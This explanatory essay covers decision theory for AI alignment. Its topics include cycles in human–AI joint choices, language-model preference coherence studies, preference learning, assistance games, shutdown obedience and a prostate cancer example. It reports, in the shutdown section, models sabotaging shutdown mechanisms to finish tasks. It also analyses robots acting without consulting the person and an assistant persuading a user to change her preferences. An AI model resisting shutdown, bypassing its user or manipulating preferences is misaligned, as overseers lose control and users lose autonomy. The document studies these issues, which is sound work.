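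## What happens when a person and an AI system decide together?

A person and her AI assistant form a group of two, but they rarely vote or bargain. More often, one of them settles some comparisons and the other settles the rest. Suppose Nora prefers the sea to the mountains and the mountains to home. She has set up her assistant to protect her deadlines, so it ranks the three the other way round. Nora decides between the sea and the mountains, and between the mountains and home. The assistant decides between the sea and home, because that choice affects her work most. Together they choose as follows:

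sea ≻ mountains ≻ home ≻ sea.

Neither Nora nor the assistant has a cycle now, but a trader could still take her money in the same way as when she had this cycle on her own. The two rankings don't have to be exact opposites. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó prove that when control can change hands and the person ranks A above B and B above C, the AI need only rank C above A for a cycle to be possible.

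### Ways of dividing the decisions

With three options and opposite rankings, there are eight ways to divide the three comparisons between the two parties. Only two produce a cycle, those in which one party chooses between the sea and home and the other settles both remaining pairs. The risk grows quickly with the number of options. With five options, if a coin toss decides who settles each of the ten comparisons, the chance of at least one cycle is 88%.

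Several rules rule out cycles altogether:

| Rule | What Nora and the assistant do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One party settles every comparison | Follow that party's ranking | The other's preferences don't count |
| Add up both parties' utilities with fixed weights | Choose the highest total | Someone has to set the weights |
| Change plans only if both agree | Keep whatever plan they have | With opposite rankings, they can never change it |
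| The assistant decides whether she travels, and Nora decides where | Rank home first, then the sea, then the mountains | With this assistant, she never travels |

Harsanyi's theorem supports the second rule. The last rule works because the assistant ranks home above both holidays, so Nora's choice between the holidays can't conflict with the assistant's decision.

Often the assistant draws up a shortlist and the person chooses from it, an arrangement that isn't in the table. Suppose Nora's assistant always shows her the two options it ranks highest. When all three options are available, it shows her home and the mountains, and she picks the mountains. If home becomes impossible, it shows her the sea and the mountains, and she picks the sea. Their choices between pairs contain no cycle, but losing an option Nora had rejected changes what she gets. An observer who saw only the bookings would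 think her preferences were inconsistent.

### How coherent are the AI's preferences?

So far, the assistant's ranking has been perfectly consistent. The largest test of whether language models have such rankings is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, "A" or "B". The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and versions of Llama and Qwen. For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias towards one letter.

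They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas answering at random would produce cycles in a quarter of them. The utilities that larger models gave to lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. So the utilities carry over to freer choices, but far from perfectly.

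The evidence on completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model as having more complete preferences if it answers more decisively and gives the same answer when the options swap places. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap. Some models always gave the same letter when they had no clear favourite, and the researchers show that counting these answers as 50–50 makes the utilities fit better. They conclude that the models were expressing indifference, but a model with a preferential gap could answer the same way.

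Sweetening the options, or making them slightly better, would help to tell the two apart. Suppose a model chooses an egg with a dollar over the same egg, and an album with a dollar over the same album, each 99% of the time. The formula then implies that the model must choose the sweetened egg over the plain album, or the sweetened album over the plain egg, with at least one of these choices made at least 95% of the time. If the model split both choices evenly, no averages and standard deviations could fit its answers. This test can expose a gap only if the list of outcomes includes slightly improved versions of the same things.

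Coherence at one time also doesn't guarantee coherence over time. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a larger sum later, its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which divides a sum n months away by 1 + kn. Such a curve produces reversals like Nora's between £100 and £110. If k is 0.2, for example, $1,000 now is worth more than $1,150 in a month, but when both payments are a year further away, the $1,150 is worth more. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, so the models with the fewest cycles in their answers also most resembled a person whose preferences change with the date.

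### Testing the axioms one at a time

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested each of the four axioms separately on models including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. To test completeness, they asked each question twice, with the options reversed the second time, and counted answers such as "incomparable" as violations. To test transitivity, they had models compare three options in pairs. Some of the options were moral, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent. Models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned in writing before answering. Prompting a model to act out an emotion, or altering its internal activity to induce one, slightly lowered compliance.

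The tests of continuity and independence provide little evidence about a model's own preferences, because Tak and colleagues told the models to maximize their money. A program that only compared average winnings would pass both. In the continuity test, it would switch from a certain $20 to a gamble between $30 and $10 once the chance of $30 passed 50%. In one independence question, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, and hardly anyone would choose the second. A model could answer every question of this kind correctly and still show Allais's pattern when one option is a certain million dollars.

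An answer can also satisfy an axiom without reflecting the reasoning before it. When offered a choice between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B wrote that it had no preferences and couldn't receive money, so it should answer "Indifferent". It then answered "B", the $30 option.

The study's most troubling result came from asking models for the lowest price at which they would sell a small item, such as a mug or notebook, and the highest price they would pay for it. People usually ask more to sell an item than they would pay for it, but every model tested did the reverse on average. If a model would sell a mug for $8 and pay $10 for it, a trader could repeatedly buy the mug from the model and sell it back at a $2 profit. This inconsistency appears only when a model has to name prices, not when it is asked about pairs of options.

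Both studies used models that are now far behind the best. Most of those in *Utility Engineering* date from 2023 and 2024, and those that Tak and colleagues examined most closely were small. If cycles have continued to decrease with model size, current models should have fewer of them, but it would be risky to infer that they have no gaps or contradictory prices.

### What forced choices hide

Many developers train AI systems on forced choices. A model writes two answers, a person has to pick one, and a second model learns from many such picks to predict which answers people will like. The developers then use these predictions to adjust the first model. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider what a system learns from this procedure about someone who can't rank the options.

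Iris has two utility functions, one for price and one for sentiment. The egg scores 0.7 on price and 0.4 on sentiment, and the album scores 0.4 and 0.7. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a person in her position, when forced to choose, averages the two scores with weights that vary from choice to choice. If Iris's weight on price averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is above 0.5 about 69% of the time, and she takes the egg whenever it is.

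A system that assumes Iris has a single utility function will score the egg 0.565 and the album 0.535. It will conclude that she prefers the egg and makes a mistake 31% of the time. If an extra dollar adds 0.01 to an option's score, the system will also choose the egg for her over the album with $2, although she doesn't prefer the egg to the album, with or without the $2.

Her choices vary most when her two utility functions disagree. She always takes the egg with a dollar over the plain egg, though the difference in utility is only 0.01, but she takes the egg over the album only 69% of the time, though the difference is apparently 0.03. Ordinary carelessness doesn't seem to explain this pattern, because it would produce more mistakes where the difference is smaller.

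Iris could remove even this clue by always taking the more expensive object when she can't decide. She would then choose the egg until someone added $30 to the album, and the system would infer that the egg is worth $30 more to her. If she always followed sentiment when undecided, it would infer that the album is worth $30 more. In both cases her answers would be complete and consistent, and the system would treat her tie-breaking habit as a value.

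The obvious remedy is to let people decline to choose. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two utility functions who could keep more than one option when the functions disagreed about which was best. From 100 such choices, their method recovered the shape of both functions. However, learning two functions this way takes more information than learning one. Real people may also decline to choose just to avoid the effort, a possibility Nielsen and Rigotti had to consider in their experiment.

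### When does an assistant have a reason to ask?

Being wrong about a person's preferences can also make an assistant less likely to consult her. Benavoli and colleagues study this with an assistance game, a type of model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors introduced. In the game, a robot tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can carry out a new plan, do nothing, or propose the plan and let the person accept or refuse.

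Suppose the robot thinks the plan is equally likely to be better than doing nothing by 4 or worse by 2. Acting at once has an expected value of 1. If the person never makes mistakes, asking her is worth 2, because she accepts the good plan and refuses the bad one. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

½ × 4(1 − e) − ½ × 2e = 2 − 3e,

which is less than 1 when e is above one-third. The robot then does better by its own reckoning to act without asking. And if it is certain that the plan is good, any chance of a mistake is a reason not to ask.

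Because Iris is forced to choose, she appears to make such mistakes 31% of the time. That rate is just low enough for the robot to consult her in this example, but a robot that treated its estimate of her preferences as certain would not. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 games in which a robot learned a person's utilities from 30 noisy choices. The robot never deferred to the person when it kept only its best estimate of her utilities, but it sometimes did when it also tracked its uncertainty, even roughly.

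They then let the person have several utility functions and report that she can't compare two options. They prove that if she makes no mistakes, deferring to her is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better for her on every function. This doesn't rule out acting without asking her. Suppose Iris has the album, and the robot knows both her functions and could swap the album for the egg. If it asks, she keeps the album. If it swaps without asking, she gets the egg, which is better on price and worse on sentiment, so swapping isn't dominated either. Benavoli and colleagues add a rule that an undecided robot takes no action, and this rule, rather than the proven result, protects her album.

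The guarantee also fails if the person and the robot disagree about the facts, as Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot is sure it will rain and thinks Ada's forecast is wrong, it has a reason to pack her umbrella whatever she replies, even if it knows her values perfectly.

### Instructions that outrank the task

The continuity axiom causes a different problem when the person tells the system to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Giving obedience a fixed bonus wouldn't reliably prevent this. If the bonus is 10 and each finished task is worth 4, the system shuts down when it has one task left but keeps going when it has three, because they are worth 12. An infinite bonus would outweigh every other difference, as an infinite penalty for killing did for Vera, so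 the system couldn't distinguish useful work from useless work.

Their solution compares plans first by whether they obey the instruction and then, if plans tie, by how well they perform the task. These two scores form the kind of vector that represented Vera's absolute duty not to kill, and ranking plans this way violates only the continuity axiom.

The first number in the vector has to depend on what the person has said. Otherwise, a system that prefers being off will try to cause a shutdown, and one that prefers being on will try to prevent it. A system that learns from examples can easily get this wrong. If the training data don't record whether the person had ordered a shutdown, and in most examples she wanted the system to stay on, it will learn to stay on even when she orders a shutdown.

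Vera's vectors were a problem because almost everything she did carried some risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by keeping a pilot on board when the autopilot is on. That is plausible for a shutdown button, but less so for a garbled message that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an order to stop. If obedience always comes first and any risk of disobeying counts, the system has to stop for that message too, however important its work is.

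### Alternatives to satisfying preferences

These proposals change the mathematics but still aim to satisfy the person's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors reject that aim. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, that a single utility function ignores values that can't be put on one scale, and that rational agents needn't maximize expected utility. They propose that the people affected negotiate standards suited to an AI system's social role, such as assistant, and that the system follow those standards.

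A standard of this kind could settle Iris's case without ranking her options. A good assistant asks before giving away a client's wedding album, whatever the client's utilities are. But people can disagree about standards, and several may apply at once. Nora's assistant could be following a good standard when it protects her deadlines, and their combined choices would still form a cycle if they divided their decisions badly. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge the challenge but leave the philosophical question aside.

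Ruth Chang, who argued that options like the egg and the album can be on a par, proposes that AI systems should recognize such choices and return them to people. The robot in the assistance game also asks the person, but it does so because the person knows something it doesn't. If two options are on a par, there may be nothing left to find out. On Chang's view, Iris can commit herself to the album, and her commitment gives her a new reason to choose it.

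This difference matters as soon as asking has any drawback. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if messages carry a penalty, a robot with a single utility function to satisfy and no uncertainty about it never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. A robot certain about Iris's gap would be in much the same position, since it would learn nothing about her present values from her answer. To follow Chang's proposal, its designers would have to give it a separate reason to ask, such as that the choice is hers. People might also tire of being asked. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants seldom said they couldn't rank two simple gambles, but such answers would probably be more common for careers or medical treatments.

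### When the interaction changes the preferences

All of this assumes that the person's preferences stay the same while the assistant learns them. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó let both parties change. At each step, they measure the divergence between the two parties' choice probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI acts if the divergence is below a lower threshold, and the human acts if it is above an upper one. In between, the human acts with a probability equal to the divergence. For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.85, and the human chooses an action 90% of the time while the AI chooses it 10% of the time. The divergence is about 0.53, so the AI still acts about 47% of the time despite having the opposite tendency.

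After every step, the AI's habits move slightly towards the action taken. The human's habits do so only when the divergence is below the lower threshold, which is when the AI acts. In simulations with two situations and two possible actions, their habits usually still differed after 200 steps but matched in most runs by 15,000 steps.

Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó present this as the AI learning from the human, but under their rules the human also learns from the AI. Suppose the human chooses an action 90% of the time and the AI chooses it 50% of the time. The divergence is then about 0.15, which is low enough for the AI to act. If each step moves both parties' habits 5% of the way towards the action taken, the human's probability of choosing that action falls on average from 90% to 88%. The AI's stays on average at 50%, because it is imitating itself. So once the two are fairly similar, the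 person drifts towards the machine. Neither party's underlying utilities affect these changes, so their agreement is no evidence that the person is getting more of what she wanted.

Real people don't follow this formula, but an assistant can influence them, so designers have to decide which of a person's preferences should count. Suppose Nora's assistant can book only the mountains, which have a utility of 0.7 for her. If it is scored on how she feels afterwards, it can raise the score to 1 by persuading her that she never liked the sea. If it must satisfy the preferences she started with, persuading her won't raise its score, but it will also ignore anything she learns along the way. The theorems concern one fixed preference relation, so they don't help designers choose between these two approaches. Benavoli and colleagues say that how an AI should keep updating its beliefs about people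 is an open question.

### Why keep expected utility at all?

The best argument for expected utility as a working model is that it reveals these problems. Expected-utility calculations yield the rule that a robot should ask only if its user errs less than a third of the time, and show that a fixed bonus for obedience eventually fails. Benavoli and colleagues similarly defend their simplified games as a way to identify what deserves attention.

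They also separate how a system learns from what it learns. A robot can assign exact probabilities to hypotheses about Iris, including the hypothesis that she has two utility functions. Critics point out that calculating such probabilities exactly can take impossibly long, but in the 1,000 simulated games, rough approximations led to decisions much like those of the most accurate method. On this approach, the robot still uses expected utility to handle uncertainty, and only the assumption that every person has a single utility function must be dropped.

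Assuming that a person has a single utility function is often harmless. Benavoli and colleagues use the example of a shop assistant deciding whether to refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back. The decision depends mostly on money and the shop's returns policy, so one utility function will probably work well enough, and it is easier to learn than several. A designer can check this by sometimes letting people answer that they can't choose, and by adding a small bonus to one option to see whether that decides the choice. If people seldom decline to choose and small bonuses usually decide close choices, a single function is good enough. If they often decline and the bonuses make no difference, the system should stop using a single function to choose for them, because their preferences don't fit one.

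## How should the scope of a coherence claim be stated?

A single utility function may work well for a shop's refunds and badly for Iris's egg and album, so claiming that someone has a utility function means little until we know which options it covers. The forum post *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* describes the resulting confusion. Some people use "utility function" to mean what a person ultimately cares about, some use it to mean how much people prefer one product to another, and programmers use it to mean a number their software optimizes.

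### Seven entries

A coherence claim is a claim that someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, ought to, or eventually will. Anyone who makes one should be able to fill in this form:

| Entry | What to state |
|---|---|
| Whose preferences | A person, a group or a composite system, and for the last two the rule that combines the members |
| Options | The outcomes and lotteries compared, and which differences between outcomes count |
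| Kind of preference | Choices, stated judgments or considered preferences |
| Time and context | One occasion, or several pooled together |
| Axioms | Which ones hold, how exactly, and on what evidence |
| Conclusion | What the theorem then implies, and how unique the result is |
| Further premise | What connects the theorem to a claim about behaviour, rationality or the future |

The options need a justification from outside the theory. *Constructive Decision Theory* lets the theorist choose the states and outcomes as part of the representation. Given that choice, any preferences that fit a formula like Ben's, in which being dry is worth more when it rains, also fit ordinary expected utility with different outcomes. We therefore learn little from the fit alone.

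The period a coherence claim covers can determine whether a system counts as coherent. The cycle in Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó's model appears only when they pool comparisons from different moments, counting A as preferred to B if the human–AI pair ever ranks A above B. This standard is harsh, because it also implies that anyone who wants tea one day and coffee the next has contradictory preferences.

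How unique the utility function is depends on whether the options include lotteries. If they don't, Mazeika and colleagues note, it is unique only up to monotonic transformation, which means any numbers that put the options in the right order will do.

People most often leave out the further premise. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Savage separated the empirical use of his axioms from the normative one at the outset. Later writers have been less careful. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that philosophers use money pumps to argue that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom, while AI safety researchers use them to argue that advanced AI systems will satisfy it. The second claim is a prediction and, unlike the first, needs a mechanism that would lead the systems to satisfy the axiom.

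### Four separate hypotheses

Another forum post, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, distinguishes four hypotheses that people tend to accept or reject together:

- **Human:** utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences, at least for AI safety research.
- **Reflection:** for any given person, there is a utility function that her values would converge to if she had enough time and resources to reflect. The post calls this the coherent extrapolated volition hypothesis.
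- **First AGI:** the first artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as people in most areas, will behave as if it is maximizing some utility function.
- **Superintelligence:** as AI systems become much more capable than people, they will behave more and more as if they are maximizing one.

The post says that the hypothesis about the first AGI doesn't logically imply the one about superintelligence, although its author would be surprised if anyone found the first plausible and not the second. In fact none of the four implies any other, because each could be false while the remaining three are true:

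| False hypothesis | How the other three could still be true |
|---|---|
| Human | People are now too inconsistent for a utility function to be a useful model, but each would settle on one after long reflection. |
| Reflection | A utility function predicts most of a person's everyday choices, but where reflection leads her depends on what she happens to consider first. |
| First AGI | The first system is as inconsistent as people are, and its successors become steadily more consistent. |
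| Superintelligence | The first system maximizes a utility function, but engineers build preferential gaps into its successors so that they are easier to shut down. |

Some commenters on the post hold such mixed views. One accepts both hypotheses about AI but rejects the one about people. Another thinks it is reasonable to believe that superintelligent systems will be consistent but that humans are "just hopeless", no matter how long they reflect.

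The table assumes that the two AI hypotheses could be false. One commenter objects that every program behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function. This is correct if the outcomes are whole histories of the world, and both hypotheses are then trivially true and follow from any premises. To make them worth debating, someone has to fill in the table's entry for options, for example by limiting the outcomes to the amount of money a system has at the end of each year.

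The human hypothesis is vague in a different way, because "useful" depends on the purpose. One commenter argues that nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so a utility function is a reasonable compromise. Another replies that he loves his children and likes chocolate, but at any given moment he is much more likely to be upset with his children than to not want chocolate. A system that mistook the steadier preference for the stronger one would assign him the wrong utility function. He wants a theory of which inconsistencies are mistakes, but doesn't know how to formalize one.

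### Four overstatements and their repairs

| Faulty sentence | Missing premise | Defensible version |
|---|---|---|
| "People have utility functions." | The people in question satisfy all four axioms over the options in question. | Over a few small money lotteries, a utility function fits a minority of people's choices exactly. |
| "Incoherent values will be exploited." | A money pump works on this kind of incoherence, someone is able and willing to run it, and the agent has no policy that blocks it. | Someone who knows an agent's cyclic preferences and controls its offers can make it pay for nothing, unless it can stick to a plan. |
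| "A system made of coherent parts is coherent." | The rule for combining the parts produces one preference relation that satisfies the axioms. | A system is coherent if it adds up its parts' utilities with fixed weights and uses one set of probabilities. |
| "Since no one satisfies the axioms, the theorems say nothing about people." | Nearly satisfying the axioms is no better than violating them badly. | If preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and nearly satisfy independence, some expected-utility function nearly describes them. |

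The defensible version of the first sentence is based on Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment with seven lotteries. It describes what people chose and does not establish what they ultimately care about.

According to *There are no coherence theorems*, the claim about exploitation seems to go back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who in 2007 offered to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". But he overlooked continuity and completeness, and overlooking completeness led him to mistake having no cycles for transitivity.

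A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* observes that money pumps for independence also need a premise about probabilities. Omar ends up with less money however the coin lands, but this is a sure loss by his own standards only if he agrees the swap doesn't affect the coin. If he believes swapping makes tails more likely, he may think the swap is worth a cent. Another commenter answers that a trader can use coins that everyone has good reason to think fair. That works in a casino, but in many real decisions there are no odds that both sides accept.

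The family that votes by majority is a counterexample to the third sentence, and so are Nora and her assistant. The converse is also false. If the family let Hana decide everything, it would be coherent even if Mia's preferences formed a cycle.

For the last repair, we need a way to measure how close "nearly" is, which the original theorem doesn't provide. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, supply one. They calibrate every lottery as Nora's friend calibrated the mountains, by finding the equally good draw between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose one lottery is as good as an α₀ chance of the best outcome and another is as good as an α₁ chance. If the person satisfies the axioms, a mixture that yields the first lottery with probability λ must be as good as a chance of

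λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁.

Now suppose that her actual answer may differ from this number, but always by less than ε. Chambers and Echenique prove that there is then a function u that represents her actual preferences, and an expected-utility function v, such that

|u(L) − v(L)| < (k − 1)ε

for every lottery L with k possible prizes, where k is at least 2. Both functions run from 0 to 1.

If ε is 0.05, the two functions differ by less than 0.05 for any lottery with two prizes. Expected utility therefore predicts her choice between two such lotteries correctly whenever their expected utilities differ by at least 0.1. With ten prizes in each lottery, the difference would have to be at least 0.9, so the guarantee is almost useless.

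A second version of the result relaxes independence directly. If independence holds once we adjust the probabilities by less than ε, and there are n possible prizes, the two functions differ by less than n²ε. When ε is 0.02, this bound is 0.18 with three prizes but 2 with ten, and a bound of 2 places no restriction on functions with values between 0 and 1.

An ε of 0.02 is small but not absurdly so. Chambers and Echenique apply a standard model of the common-ratio effect to prizes of $3,000 and $4,000, and find that raising the 25% chance of $3,000 to 27% is enough to remove the reversal. This result covers only the four lotteries in that example, but the theorem needs a bound that holds for all lotteries. The theorem also requires completeness, transitivity and continuity to hold exactly, so it doesn't apply to Nora's cycle, Iris's gap or Vera's refusal to take any risk of killing.

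### A patient, a doctor and an AI system

Suppose Martin, who is 62, has prostate cancer that hasn't spread. A bowel condition rules out radiotherapy, so his options are surgery and active monitoring, which involves regular tests and treatment if the cancer progresses. The hospital's AI system asks him a series of either-or questions about possible outcomes, fits a utility function to his answers, and reports that monitoring is the better option by his own values. His urologist recommends surgery.

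The best evidence about these options comes from a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report cancer outcomes over a median of 15 years, and *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues) reports the side effects.

| | Monitoring | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
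| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Wore pads for urinary leakage, years 7–12 | 9–11% | 18–24% |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse, year 7 | 30% | 18% |

The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance. "Monitoring" also describes the initial plan more than the treatment the men received, since 61% of those assigned to it had had surgery or radiotherapy by the end of follow-up.

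To keep the arithmetic short, suppose Martin cares only about the cancer spreading, which costs him 1 unit of utility, and about losing his erections, which costs him w. The expected cost of monitoring is 0.094 + 0.70w, and that of surgery is 0.047 + 0.82w. Monitoring is better if

0.12w > 0.047, that is, if w is greater than about 0.39.

The AI system estimates w at 0.5, so it favours monitoring. But by year 12, only 13–17% of men in each group still had firm enough erections. If the system used that year's figures, the groups would differ by at most four percentage points. It would then favour monitoring only if w were about 1.2 or more, so the same answers from Martin would favour surgery. A better description of the outcomes would count the years he keeps his sexual function. The calculation also assumes that the two harms add up, because the percentages show how many men had each problem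 but not how many had both.

The completed form for the AI system's claim looks like this:

| Entry | Martin's case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | Martin's alone | Assumed |
| | Martin, the urologist and the AI system rank the options as one agent | False |
| Options | Average risks for men in the trial | Known |
| | Martin's own risks are average, and two harms at one date describe the outcomes well enough | Assumed |
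| Kind of preference | Forced answers to hypothetical questions | Known |
| Time and context | One session after the diagnosis | Known |
| | His answers would be the same next month | Assumed |
| Axioms | No cycles in the answers he gave | Known |
| | Completeness, independence and continuity | Assumed |
| Conclusion | If every assumption holds, his utility function is unique up to scale and favours monitoring | Known |
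| Further premise | He ought to have the treatment with the higher expected utility | Assumed |
| | Patients reliably receive the treatment they prefer | False |

Martin may not want the decision to rest on his preferences alone. Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues (2020), in *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded*, pooled surveys of 7,169 patients and found that 62% wanted to decide together with their doctor, 32% wanted a more active role, and 5% wanted a passive one. In a shared decision, the doctor may contribute only knowledge, not values. If the urologist thinks surgery would lower Martin's risk of spread by 10 percentage points instead of 4.7, monitoring is better only if w exceeds 0.83. The urologist and the AI system could then give opposite advice while using the same utility function for Martin.

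In practice, doctors' recommendations often don't reflect patients' values. Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017), in *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, followed men treated at four US veterans' hospitals. Of the patients whose urologist recommended surgery or radiotherapy, 82% had one of them, compared with 5% of those whose urologist recommended surveillance. The men's initial preferences predicted neither the recommendation nor the treatment, but they had stated those preferences before they knew they had cancer, so some may have changed their minds for good reasons. Urologists also rarely discussed how much sex mattered to a patient, which is the number Martin's calculation depends on.

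Other evidence is a little more favourable to doctors. *Concordance between influential adverse treatment outcomes and localized prostate cancer treatment decisions* found that 61% of 224 men received a treatment that matched the side effects they said had influenced them, though with only two categories of treatment, many matches would occur by chance. Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions* covers a later study in which only the doctor's recommendation predicted treatment. Patients in that study were satisfied and felt little conflict about the decision, which may mean that doctors had taken their preferences into account. Either way, a utility function inferred from the treatment Martin received could reflect his urologist's opinion.

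Completeness is the most doubtful of the axioms here. Ryan and San Miguel (2003), in *Revisiting the axiom of completeness in health care*, note that studies of patients' preferences assume it, although people aren't used to making choices about health care. Scherr and colleagues could compare treatment with preferences for 211 men, 75 of whom started out with no preference or were open to both kinds of treatment. The AI system forced Martin to answer, so it couldn't detect a gap in his preferences. If his trade-off is unsettled, with w anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, he has no preference between monitoring and surgery, and the system's recommendation comes from how it averages his answers.

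The wording of the questions matters too. Abellan (2024) asked people about seven health states and found little evidence of intransitive choices, but some people preferred one option when ranking and another when choosing. Many also wanted more time in a state only up to a point. This violates none of the four axioms, but it means a system can't give each year in poor health a fixed value and add up the values.

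The AI system's own preferences matter only if it gives advice of its own rather than just doing arithmetic with Martin's answers, and the evidence for that case is mixed. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested language models on 100 "ladders" of systematically varied statements and found their preferences less coherent than earlier work had suggested. It argues that coherence should be tested by whether preferences generalize to new cases, not by whether a utility function fits a fixed list of answers. In *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, GPT-5.5 agreed with a hospital's specialists more often about treatments that follow standard guidelines than about individual surgical plans. Agreement with specialists also doesn't measure whether advice fits what the patient wants.

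The AI system can therefore defend a narrower claim than the one it gave Martin. It can say that monitoring has a slightly higher expected utility for him than surgery if his risks are average, his answers reflect a settled trade-off, and sexual function at year 7 is the right thing to count. His urologist can check all three conditions in one appointment by explaining how his tumour differs from the average, letting him answer that he can't choose, and asking which years matter most to him.
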